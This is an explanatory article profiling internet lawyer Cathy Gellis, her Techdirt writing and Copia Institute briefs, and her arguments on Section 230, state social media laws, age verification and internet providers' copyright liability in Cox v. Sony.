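# Cathy Gellis: from web developer to internet lawyer and Techdirt writer

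## Who is Cathy Gellis, and how did she move from building websites to internet law?

Cathy Gellis (Catherine R. Gellis in court filings) is an American lawyer who practices in the San Francisco Bay Area. She works on online speech, copyright and internet services' liability for what their users post. She writes regularly for Techdirt, a blog on technology law and policy, and drafts legal filings for the Copia Institute, a think tank that belongs to the same small company. Many of those filings are amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, in which someone outside a lawsuit tries to inform or persuade the judges. Before law school, she built and ran websites for a living.

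### From webmaster to lawyer

Before she worked on the internet, Gellis earned a BA in mass communications and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley. Her honors thesis was about how university undergraduates adopted the internet, according to Stanford Law School's *Cathy Gellis*, a speaker biography from a conference on e-commerce. She had also wanted to be a journalist. In a Techdirt comment thread, she said she trained in print media, then moved to blogging and later to law.

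In between, Gellis worked as a web developer. In Techdirt's *A Guy Walks Into A Bra* (2021), she recalls going to monthly meetings of local internet professionals in the late 1990s, then out to dinner with a group made up mostly of men. Her jobs took her to Silicon Valley and to France as a webmaster, building and maintaining an organization's site. According to her Stanford Law School biography, she worked between the engineers and the marketing staff, turning the needs of both into something that worked on the web.

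Her stated reason for leaving web development is half-joking. According to her biography at LexLab, a law and technology program at UC Law San Francisco, she was "frustrated that people were making the law without asking for her opinion" and became a lawyer to help them not make it badly. State of the Net's *Cathy Gellis* (2018), another conference biography, includes nearly the same sentence. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so this is best taken as Gellis's own account of her motives.

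She earned her law degree at Boston University, with a concentration in intellectual property. None of her biographies includes the year of either degree or of her admission to the California bar. The earliest dated record of her practice is a case that was under way by early 2013.

### Clients and cases

That case was *Recouvreur v. Carreon*, which grew out of a quarrel over cartoons. In June 2012 Charles Carreon, a lawyer for the humor site FunnyJunk, wrote to Matthew Inman, who draws the web comic The Oatmeal. The letter demanded $20,000 over a blog post, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Inman responded with a fundraiser for charity. Carreon sued Inman, the fundraising platform and the charities, then dropped the suit. By then he had attracted a good deal of mockery. One anonymous critic registered charles-carreon.com and wrote a blog there parodying his voice.

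According to Public Citizen's *Recouvreur v. Carreon*, Carreon threatened to sue the blogger for trademark infringement and cybersquatting, which means registering a web address to exploit someone else's name. He also threatened the company that had registered the address unless it revealed who the blogger was. Gellis represented the blogger with Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at Public Citizen, a consumer group. They asked a federal court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling that would settle the parties' rights before Carreon sued. Waiting was risky because Carreon had said he would hold off suing until free legal help had lost interest, according to Techdirt's *Charles Carreon Finally Drops Appeal, Admits Whole Thing Was Dumb*.

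The blogger lost his anonymity when the registrar put his real name, Christopher Recouvreur, into its public records, and he amended his complaint to use it. He won on everything else. Carreon avoided the process servers for some time and then agreed to have judgment entered against him, apparently without realizing that this exposed him to a claim for the other side's legal fees. Levy's *Attorney Fee Award Against Charles Carreon for Abusive Trademark Litigation* divides the $46,100.25 that Judge Richard Seeborg awarded into $8,450 for the dispute over the costs of serving Carreon and $37,650.25 for the work that followed the request for fees. The judge called Carreon's tactics in that last phase "unnecessary, vexatious, and costly," in a passage that Techdirt reprinted. Carreon gave up his appeal in September 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Charles Carreon*.

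The case is a weaker precedent for satirists than the sum suggests, because the money was mostly a penalty for how Carreon had litigated. Seeborg declined to call the trademark threats frivolous, reasoning that Carreon might have raised debatable points if he had mounted a defense. Since Carreon conceded, no judge had to decide whether a critic may use a target's name as a web address.

The detailed coverage of the case also calls for some caution because much of it appeared on Techdirt, whose founder, Mike Masnick, wrote in *Charles Carreon Claims A First Amendment Right To Make Vexatious Legal Threats* (2013) that he considered both Levy and Gellis friends. Courthouse News, an outside legal news service, confirms that Gellis was one of Recouvreur's lawyers, though its figure for the award leaves out the $8,450.

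Her work for college radio drew less attention but probably affected more people. US law lets a station stream recorded music without asking each record company, provided it pays royalties at set rates and reports what it played. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of judges at the Library of Congress, sets those rates. Gellis and a Washington lawyer, David Golden, represented College Broadcasters, Inc., an association of student stations. In September 2013, after an earlier rate case was sent back to the board on appeal, they asked the judges to readopt a settlement with SoundExchange, the body that collects the royalties. They pointed out that the only party that had seemed to object had since explained that it did not object to the settlement itself. The board adopted those terms in its final determination in April 2014.

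A second settlement followed that October, covering 2016 to 2020. College Broadcasters, Inc.'s *CBI and SoundExchange Reach Settlement On Many Webcasting Issues* (2014) announced that royalties for the vast majority of student stations would not change for five years. The settlement also let eligible stations pay an extra $100 instead of keeping the normal playlist records, and more stations qualified than before. In November 2014, Gellis signed a comment for College Broadcasters, Inc. explaining that many student stations could not keep those records, given their budgets and aging equipment.

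The board accepted the agreement with minor technical changes, according to College Broadcasters, Inc.'s *Webcasting Rates and Terms to Improve for Educational Student Stations Under Settlement* (2015). Negotiating with SoundExchange was harder than getting the board's approval. The board must adopt a settlement if nobody objects, and if someone does, it may refuse only when the terms lack a reasonable basis.

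Gellis's briefs on government surveillance got worse results. *Jewel v. National Security Agency* began in 2008, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued on behalf of AT&T customers over the agency's mass collection of communications. Gellis wrote for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which was not a party. Gellis, Page and Porter (2014), in *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, argued that one constitutional right can depend on another. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. They argued that if the government searches everyone's communications, it also picks up what defendants tell their lawyers, which undermines the Sixth Amendment right to counsel and the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. They added that the court should presume harm, because the government had destroyed the evidence of what it collected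 and nobody could now measure or repair the damage.

A month later, Gellis, Page and colleagues (2014) raised the same concern before a federal appeals court in *Smith v. Obama*, a case about the government's collection of telephone records. The government had collected the details of calls but not their content. Gellis and her colleagues argued that even a list of who called which lawyer reveals enough to damage the confidential relationship between lawyer and client.

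In August 2015, when *Jewel* itself was on appeal, Gellis signed NACDL's *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* (2015). The appeals court upheld the case's dismissal in August 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on June 13, 2022, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). EFF, which lost, saw the outcome as in effect accepting the government's claim that the program was too secret to challenge in open court. Because the case ended over secrecy, it did not resolve the argument about lawyers and clients.

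*Jewel* also shows how little formal power an amicus has. Unlike a party, an amicus cannot introduce evidence, settle or appeal, and the judges need not respond to anything in its brief. It may not have a right to file, either. NACDL had to ask the trial court for permission, which the court granted that December in the *Order Granting NACDL's Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2014), published by EFF. Appeals courts also want to know who is behind a brief. The *Computer Scientists and Technologists Amicus Brief* (2016), from another suit against the NSA, includes the standard declarations that no party's lawyer wrote any of it, no party paid for it, and both sides consented to the filing.

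An amicus can tell the court something the parties left out. The parties argue about their own dispute, but the ruling may bind thousands of people whom neither side represents. An association of defense lawyers can describe how surveillance affects a conversation with a client, and a website owner can describe how a new law would affect a comment section. It is usually hard to tell whether a brief influenced a judge unless the opinion cites it.

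### Techdirt, Floor64 and the Copia Institute

Most of Gellis's later briefs come from a website owner of that kind. People mix up three names connected with it. Floor64, Inc. is a small private company in Redwood City, California, Techdirt is its publication, which Masnick started in 1997, and the Copia Institute is its think tank. According to the site's description of the business and the Copia Institute's comments to the US Copyright Office on artificial intelligence, Floor64 manages both Techdirt and the institute. The biography in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Cathy Gellis* mistakenly lists Copia as Techdirt's owner.

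Copia started out as a think tank rather than a litigation shop. Techdirt's *Announcing The Copia Institute* (2015) described "a think tank for the information era" and a two-day summit in San Jose that would bring together companies, policy experts and ordinary internet users. When a skeptical reader asked what this meant in practice, Leigh Beadon of Techdirt listed research reports, wider use of open licenses, and a public statement of principles for technology companies to sign, but did not mention court filings. When another reader dismissed think tanks as spin, Masnick replied that the founders had hesitated to use the term for that reason.

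Gellis's briefs for Copia include ones in *Gonzalez v. Google*, *Moody v. NetChoice* and *NetChoice v. Murrill*, on platform liability and state social media laws, and one in *Cox v. Sony*, on the copyright liability of internet providers. She also writes for Techdirt, and a 2018 conference biography called her a regular contributor. She has her own law practice as well. A more recent Stanford Law School speaker page, *Cathy Gellis*, gives her title as "Attorney/Outside Policy Counsel," meaning a lawyer who advises organizations on policy from outside their staff. LexLab lists her as a research fellow, without dates.

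Her two jobs at Floor64 overlap. In early June 2026, her Techdirt profile listed 254 posts. The newest, from June 4, explained a brief that Copia had filed that week in *Murrill*, a challenge to a Louisiana law on young people's use of social media. She wrote the post in the first person plural, with phrases such as "as we explained to the court." Many of her posts explain Copia's briefs in this way.

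The posts are useful because legal briefs are hard to read and she explains hers clearly, but she writes as an advocate. The *Murrill* post quotes one line of Louisiana's argument in order to rebut it, and describes the appeals court that will decide the case as the place "where the First Amendment goes to die." Readers who want Louisiana's best case or the court's reasoning need to read the state's brief and the opinion.

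Floor64 also has a stake in these disputes because Techdirt's posts have more than 1.7 million reader comments, and a change in the law on user comments would affect the company directly. Copia therefore has first-hand knowledge of the issue and a reason to favor a particular outcome.

### Two rules for one small website

Nearly everything Gellis argues about involves intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a service that carries or hosts other people's material for what those people do with it. American law has no single rule on this, and the two most important rules work quite differently.

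Suppose a retired guitarist runs a website for the bands of one town, with a comment section and a page where members can upload recordings. One night, without the guitarist's knowledge, a visitor posts a comment falsely accusing a local music teacher of stealing from pupils, and somebody else uploads a hit song copied from a commercial album.

The teacher can sue the person who wrote the comment, but Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, limits suits against the guitarist. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. So the guitarist, unlike a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter, generally can't be held liable as a publisher, and a judge can dismiss the claim early, before the costs of a full lawsuit mount up.

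Section 230 still applies if the teacher writes in the next morning to complain and the guitarist leaves the comment up. A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997 that the protection continues after a complaint, and other courts have since agreed. The statute also protects the guitarist for deleting the comment. It does not cover the guitarist's own words, so if the guitarist had written the accusation, the teacher could sue over it like any other libel.

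This leaves the teacher able to sue only the commenter, who may be anonymous. If so, the teacher must first persuade a court to order the commenter's identity revealed, and lawyers who defend anonymous speakers, as Gellis does, resist such orders when the underlying claim looks weak. The teacher's claim here is good, but proving it still takes trouble and expense. Critics of Section 230 are right to count that burden as a real drawback of the law.

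Section 230 doesn't cover the song because it expressly does not affect intellectual property law, so the record company can bring a copyright claim against the site as well as the uploader. One possible claim against the site is contributory infringement, which is liability for helping or encouraging another person to infringe. The damages can be frightening for a hobbyist. Without proof of what the owner lost, a court may award up to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

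For copyright claims, the guitarist needs a different protection, the safe harbor in section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It protects a site from damages for its users' infringement, but only if the site meets certain conditions. The guitarist must have registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints and must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The guitarist loses the protection if the site profits directly from infringement it could control. Once the guitarist knows about the infringing song or receives a proper notice from the record company, the guitarist must remove it promptly. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site restores the song after ten to fourteen business days unless the company goes to court.

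Missing a condition does not make the guitarist liable, because the record company would still have to prove infringement and the site's responsibility for it. But the guitarist would have to fight that case without the safe harbor, and few people running a site as a hobby could afford to.

So the two complaints that arrive the next morning put very different pressure on the guitarist, who can read the teacher's letter, think about whether it is true, and decide. With the record company's notice, the safe course is to remove the song at once, even if the notice might be wrong, because waiting puts the guitarist's legal protection at risk and removal has almost no downside. Internet access providers, which carry traffic but do not host it, have their own version of the safe harbor. They have no file to take down, and the condition that matters most for them concerns repeat infringers, for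 whom the penalty is losing their connection altogether.

Gellis also points out that Section 230 protects a "user" as well as a "provider." Answering a reader on Techdirt about a brief against a Florida social media law, she wrote that Copia needs the protection in both roles. It hosts other people's comments on its own site, and it shares its own writing on platforms owned by others, which she believes would not be available to it without Section 230.

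## What does she argue about Section 230 and laws restricting social media?

Gellis thinks Congress got Section 230 right in 1996 and should mostly leave it alone. Her argument is more about the cost of being in a lawsuit than about who wins. She explained it for newcomers in *An Introduction to Section 230, With Cathy Gellis*, a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

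### The cost of being sued

Anyone who says something online relies on a chain of services to post, send and store it. Gellis calls these services "helpers" and argues that none of them could afford to be liable for everything that billions of people might say. They include email providers, broadband companies, online encyclopedias and anyone with a Facebook page. A parent who posts a photo of a child there has the same protection as the guitarist, whether the parent deletes a stranger's insult or leaves up an argument that started while the parent was offline.

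Sites would delete anything doubtful if they were liable for what they left up, and would stop moderating if they were liable for what they deleted. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards, which gave other services a reason not to moderate. Gellis argues that Congress wanted as much good material and as little bad material online as possible, so it protected services that tried to achieve both, even if they sometimes made mistakes.

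Gellis argues that a platform's right to choose what it carries comes from the First Amendment, which protects editorial judgment, and not from Section 230, as people often assume. Section 230, she says, makes that right affordable to defend. Without it, a site with a winning constitutional defense could run out of money in the first year of a three-year case. She therefore calls the statute "a rule of civil procedure," meaning that its main function is to end a case before the expensive part begins.

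In *Brief Amicus Curiae of M. Chris Riley*, Gellis (2023) gave the Supreme Court estimates of what it costs to defend a lawsuit. Asking a judge to dismiss a case at the outset can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, and discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, costs far more. Defending one frivolous claim can cost more than a startup is worth. The estimates come from Engine Advocacy, a startup advocacy group and one of her clients in the case, but they are not surprising for American litigation.

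Her best example is Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube. Universal Music sued it over users' uploads, and Veoh spent years arguing that it qualified for the DMCA safe harbor. The courts agreed, but Veoh had gone bankrupt by the time the case ended. Techdirt's own experience fits her argument less well, because the lawsuit described in the brief was mostly about Techdirt's own articles, which Section 230 does not cover, and only partly about a reader's comment. According to the brief, the company lost money and time and its editor lost sleep over the suit, even though the disputed speech stayed online.

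She also opposes most proposals to reform the law because of the cost of litigation. If Congress limited the protection to small companies, for example, or excluded some harmful category of speech, plaintiffs could dispute whether a site was still protected, and the site would have to pay lawyers to prove that it was. Gellis says it might as well have fought the original claim. With enough exceptions, the law would remain in force but provide no protection. She points to FOSTA, a 2018 amendment that removed protection against some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk liability.

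Craigslist's decision is good evidence that exceptions suppress lawful speech, but weaker evidence that a few more would amount to repeal. Section 230 has had an exception for intellectual property from the start and one for sex trafficking since 2018, and courts still use it to end cases. Gellis herself would amend the statute to remove both exceptions. She calls her changes narrow, but record companies would disagree, because without the intellectual property exception they could no longer sue websites over their users' uploads.

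### Recommendations and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Gellis wrote her brief for *Gonzalez v. Google*, the first case in which the Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230. ISIS gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube had helped ISIS by recommending its videos. Gellis filed the brief on January 19, 2023, for the Copia Institute, Engine Advocacy and Chris Riley, who runs a small Mastodon server for people in technology policy. Mastodon is a network of thousands of independent sites that together work a bit like Twitter.

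The family argued that YouTube creates something of its own when it selects a video and serves it to a viewer, and that Section 230 covers only what someone else provided. The US Justice Department similarly argued that Section 230 covered YouTube for hosting the videos but not for recommending them. There is a good case for this view, since ISIS made the videos but did not decide who would see them next.

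Gellis replied that nobody can display content without choosing how. Even listing it by date takes an algorithm. Techdirt lets readers rate comments as insightful, funny or abusive, and its software uses the ratings to set how each comment appears. If such choices made a site the author of its users' comments, she argued, the statute could never apply. She drew on *Force v. Facebook*, a 2019 appeals court decision, to propose that a service becomes a creator of content only when it helps make the content objectionable. Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site, had done that by making users answer discriminatory questions, while YouTube had only shown videos that were already odious.

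Her test works well for defamation, where the words themselves cause the harm. It works less well when the complaint is about targeting, because a video can do more damage if software shows it to the people most likely to be drawn in. A court could also protect a list in date order, which treats all readers alike, without protecting a recommendation aimed at one reader.

Gellis's argument about the practical difficulties was stronger. To keep terrorists off a service, someone has to decide who is a terrorist, and the US government kept Nelson Mandela on its watch lists until 2008. Riley might also have to judge posts in languages he can't read.

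In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that platforms had not aided an ISIS attack in Istanbul by hosting and recommending ISIS material. The Gonzalez family's claims were nearly the same, so the justices sent their case back without interpreting Section 230, and lower courts still had to decide whether the law covers recommendations. In Techdirt's *Dear Supreme Court*, Copia had said it would call it a win if platforms could "live on to fight another day," and by that standard it won.

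### Claims about design

Plaintiffs had also found that they could get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents of teenagers who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snapchat over a feature that let users show how fast they were moving. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the suit go ahead. EFF, which usually defends Section 230, agreed with the court.

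In Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* (2021), Gellis argued that the case was about users expressing themselves in a harmful way, because one of the boys had opened the app to document their speed. In her view, a complaint about the design of a tool for expression is always a complaint about what people expressed with it. That goes too far, because the parents' theory was that the feature encouraged reckless driving, and the crash would have been just as deadly if nobody had ever seen the picture.

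Courts have become more receptive to such claims since then. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over features of Instagram that allegedly addict young people. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the content it published.

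Where Section 230 does apply, an injured person, like the music teacher, can sue only the wrongdoer, who may be hard to find or have no money. A woman suing as Jane Doe brought a sex-trafficking claim against Meta, alleging that it had failed to keep traffickers off Instagram and that its algorithms connected them with vulnerable people. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided that November, three Ninth Circuit judges held that Section 230 barred the trafficking claim on both theories, but they revived another part of her suit.

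Gellis acknowledges that such cases are painful. In an earlier brief about a website for gun sales, she warned that judges who see a worthy plaintiff will be tempted to ignore the statute. She would rather pursue the people who did the harm and, where platforms need pressure to act, find other ways to regulate them. But she did not tell her ITIF interviewers what those ways might be, and people in Doe's position need a more specific answer.

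### The August 2026 ruling

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit addressed an argument similar to Gellis's argument about cost. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that thousands of plaintiffs accuse Meta of designing products that harm young people, and that in March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to one young woman. In a related group of cases from states, school districts and local governments, a trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed at once.

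A defendant normally has to wait until a case is over before appealing. Courts make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right.

The Ninth Circuit (2026) disagreed, holding that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit." The statute includes the words "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws, but the judges read them as a rule about which state laws still apply, not as a guarantee against trial. They noted that Congress had written such a guarantee explicitly in an antitrust statute, which gives defendants a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." They admitted that their court had used the word "immunity" loosely in the past. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to rule directly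 on the question, gave the same answer in 2016.

The trial judge can still dismiss the music teacher's claim against the guitarist. But if the judge wrongly refuses, the guitarist may have to pay for discovery and even a trial before an appeals court will review the mistake. A defendant can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge refused when Meta asked to do so with an earlier group of claims.

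On the podcast, Gellis said that because of Section 230 "the court cases cannot go forward." That now overstates the law in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, but it is still a coherent view of Section 230's purpose, and the court itself once said something similar. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, cited a 2008 decision by a larger panel of the court, which said that Section 230 must spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles." The August panel did not discuss that passage. EFF, for which Sophia Cope wrote the piece, expects the ruling to encourage services to remove users' posts in response to baseless threats.

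Litigation burdens plaintiffs too, though, and the judges noted that a company might appeal early to impose cost and delay on its opponent. Gellis's argument considers how a lawsuit harms the service and the people who speak through it, but not how another year of waiting harms someone with a good claim. The ruling also did not settle whether Section 230 covers the claims against Meta. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the companies can appeal on that question when the trial court has finished.

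### *Moody* and the right to moderate

Copia relies on the First Amendment itself to oppose state laws that regulate social media directly. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged the laws, and the Supreme Court took up the cases together as *Moody v. NetChoice*. In December 2023 Copia joined Riley and Bluesky, another alternative to Twitter, in filing a brief that supported the companies, according to Techdirt's *Because The Fifth Circuit Again Did Something Ridiculous* (2024).

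Gellis had already made the constitutional argument in *Gonzalez*. She wrote that a state clearly can't make one man with a server carry posts he objects to, and that people don't lose the right to refuse when they form a company or when the company grows as big as Google. Texas argued that size did matter, because a few companies host so much public debate that they resemble telephone networks, which have to carry everyone's calls.

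In July 2024 all nine justices agreed to send the cases back, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. A majority added that Texas was probably violating the First Amendment by interfering with feeds like Facebook's. CCIA (2024) called this a 6-3 ruling for online speech but acknowledged that the companies might have to change the scope of their challenge. The Texas case was still pending in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, when Gellis wrote about it in June 2026.

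The win in *Moody* also gave Section 230's opponents a new argument. If a feed is the platform's own expression, as the majority said, then perhaps a recommendation is not information that someone else provided. The Third Circuit accepted this reasoning in August 2024, in a suit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old who had tried a dangerous "challenge" from a video the platform had recommended.

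Gellis's *Gonzalez* brief, which predates *Moody*, contains a partial answer. Every publisher exercises editorial judgment, and Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's material. If exercising editorial judgment cancelled that protection, it would cover nothing. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the new argument in Jane Doe's case, so the two appeals courts now disagree, and the question the Supreme Court avoided in *Gonzalez* is still open.

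### *Murrill* and age verification

Louisiana's age-verification law, Act 456, requires social media companies to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. NetChoice sued, and on December 15, 2025, Judge John deGravelles permanently blocked the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025), he blocked it mainly because the state had not shown that the law was narrow enough to avoid burdening speech needlessly, even if social media does harm minors. Louisiana appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

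Gellis explained Copia's brief in Techdirt's *In NetChoice V. Murrill, The Copia Institute Asks The Fifth Circuit*. Copia argued that the law would hurt the young people it is meant to help, who have First Amendment rights of their own. A parental consent rule could cut off a source of help for those whose parents are absent or dangerous. Copia also argued that the law would hurt adults, who would have to prove their age, give up their anonymity, and risk identity theft if someone hacked the records. Finally, it argued that a court that accepted this law would find it hard to reject harsher ones.

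Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, says the law merely regulates minors' "commercial transactions" with social media companies, according to MediaPost's *Louisiana AG Presses Appeals Court To Lift Block On Parental Consent Law* (2026). The state also compares online age checks to offline ones. Gellis answered that a shop that won't sell a teenager cigarettes still lets the teenager in to buy other things. A reader replied under her post that shops keep cigarettes apart from other goods, while social media mixes everything together. The same reader, who had skimmed the law, asked where it favored some ideas over others, as she claimed. Her post points only to the law's complicated definition of which platforms it covers, without giving a specific example.

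The point about adults is the strongest of the three, since a site can't tell which users are minors without checking everyone. Gellis overstates it when she says there is no way to ask people's age without also asking who they are. Some systems estimate age from a face or have a third party confirm it without passing on a name, though users still have to trust whoever does the checking.

Her evidence that such laws hurt young people comes from Australia, which banned younger teenagers from major platforms in December 2025. She links to two posts on Techdirt itself, about disabled children becoming isolated and teenagers getting less news. She also argues that generations have grown up online since the dial-up bulletin boards of the 1980s and turned out fine, but those boards had little in common with Instagram. The judge's reasoning doesn't depend on these arguments, because he was willing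 to assume that social media causes harm.

In her post, she argues at length about when courts should grant preliminary injunctions, which block a law during a lawsuit, but the injunction in *Murrill* is permanent and followed a full ruling on the law (NetChoice, 2025). That puts NetChoice in a better position than she suggests.

In June Gellis wrote that most courts to consider such laws had found them unconstitutional. Appeals courts have since ruled for states in several cases. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio that month, and on Techdirt's *netchoice* page Masnick blamed the decision on moral panic. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. In October it also rejected a challenge to a Georgia law for under-16s, according to the headline of Reason's *Eleventh Circuit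 Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

Louisiana was still pressing its appeal in mid-June, and no decision has come to light since. Meanwhile, the Fifth Circuit is reconsidering a Texas law that makes companies filter what minors see. In July, three of its judges partly upheld a block on that law, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. On October 28, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the full court threw out their opinion and agreed to rehear the case. If the full court rules before the judges in *Murrill* do, those judges will have to follow its First Amendment ruling.

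## Why does she say copyright liability for internet providers violates the First Amendment?

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so when record companies sue internet providers over their customers' piracy, Gellis turns to the First Amendment. She argues that a provider that risks huge damages for keeping accused customers will disconnect them, and that those customers then lose their means of speaking before any court has found that they broke the law. She made this argument in a September 2025 brief to the Supreme Court in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In Techdirt's *Something Good The Supreme Court Could Do*, she called it the brief "I have been waiting my career to write."

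### A billion dollars for 10,017 works

In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices accusing its customers of sharing songs through BitTorrent, a system for swapping files directly between users' computers. The notices identified connections by IP address but did not identify the people using them. Cox's 13-strike policy began with polite warnings and could end in disconnection. Over those two years, Cox cut off 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*.

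More than 50 labels sued Cox in 2018. Cox could not use the DMCA safe harbor because it had already lost that protection in a case brought by BMG, a music publisher. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, had held that Cox did not reasonably carry out a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded the labels $1 billion.

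That comes to about $99,830 a work. The legal minimum of $750 a work would have totaled about $7.5 million. The Fourth Circuit later rejected one of the jury's two grounds for liability and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox said a retrial could still cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). That is roughly the maximum of $150,000 a work.

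Suppose a family pays $100 a month for internet access, and the provider has received copyright notices about three songs shared from its account. At the jury's rate, those songs could cost the provider about $300,000, which is 250 years of the family's bills. Even a 1 percent chance of paying that has an expected cost of $3,000, or two and a half years of bills. Investigating would also cost money, and might not reveal whether a parent, a teenager or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password had shared the songs. The provider's safest choice is to disconnect the whole household, even if it doubts the notices.

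### Prior restraint and repeat infringers

Gellis calls this a prior restraint, a government measure that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful. She relies on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban books, but distributors feared prosecution and stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

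In her brief for the Copia Institute, Gellis argues that copyright notices have a similar effect. The labels treated repeated accusations as proof that Cox knew its customers were infringing, and treated its failure to disconnect them as wrongdoing. Disconnecting customers also prevents their future lawful speech. She cites *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court refused to let a state shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed.

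Her argument depends partly on how often the accusations are wrong. In the BMG case, the trial judge dismissed all of one plaintiff's claims because that plaintiff had no right to enforce the copyrights. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, since a notice from the wrong owner can still describe real piracy. Cox testified that some complaints named IP addresses that nobody on its network was using. That is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the 163,000 notices were mistaken.

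Her claim that false accusers face little risk is better supported. The DMCA lets people sue over knowingly false takedown notices, but these suits rarely succeed. Gellis cites a mother who fought Universal Music for years over a video of her child dancing to a song. She adds that on sites that count accusations as "strikes," one notice may lead people to delete lawful work because they cannot risk losing their accounts.

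Gellis also argues that "infringer" in the DMCA's condition on repeat infringers must mean someone a court has found to have infringed, because otherwise the law makes providers punish people on accusation alone. The Fourth Circuit had rejected that reading in the BMG case, holding that an infringer is anyone who infringes. Her reading would also leave the condition with little practical effect, since a repeat infringer would need two final judgments and few file-sharers ever face one.

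The statute's wording helps her argument more, because it requires disconnection only in "appropriate circumstances." As she points out, courts had read that phrase to give providers some flexibility. She is also right that the takedown rules do not apply to Cox. But the repeat-infringer condition does, so she overstates her case when she says Cox's safe harbor "should never have been in jeopardy."

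### *Packingham* and the loss of a connection

Gellis next argues that disconnection would be too severe even for someone a court had found guilty. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. If a state cannot keep people convicted of such serious crimes off social media, she reasons, the law should not push providers to cut off a music pirate's entire internet connection. Disconnection blocks email, job applications and political argument as well as illegal downloads.

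North Carolina made it a crime for Packingham to use a whole class of websites anywhere, whereas a customer whom Cox drops can sign up with another provider if there is one. Gellis replies that many Americans have only one realistic choice of broadband company. Her argument is therefore strongest in places with little competition.

*Packingham* rested on the right to speak and receive information, which a person can hardly exercise online without a connection. The ruling did not depend on a right to internet access, so it is not undermined by Corwin's (2026) objection, in *No Safe Harbor SCOTUS Scuttles the DMCA*, that the Constitution lists no such right. It is harder for Gellis to explain why disconnecting someone for piracy raises a constitutional problem when disconnecting them for an unpaid bill does not. She would say that the law pressures the provider only in the first case.

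She also points out that one "subscriber" may be a hospital, a university, a military barracks or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers. Cutting off such an account punishes people nobody has accused of anything. This part of her argument does not depend on infringers having a right to internet access.

### *Vullo* and private lawsuits

Gellis relies on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that a New York insurance regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with the group because she disliked its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not suppress speech indirectly by threatening third parties. Gellis argues that copyright law does the same thing by threatening Cox in order to reach its customers.

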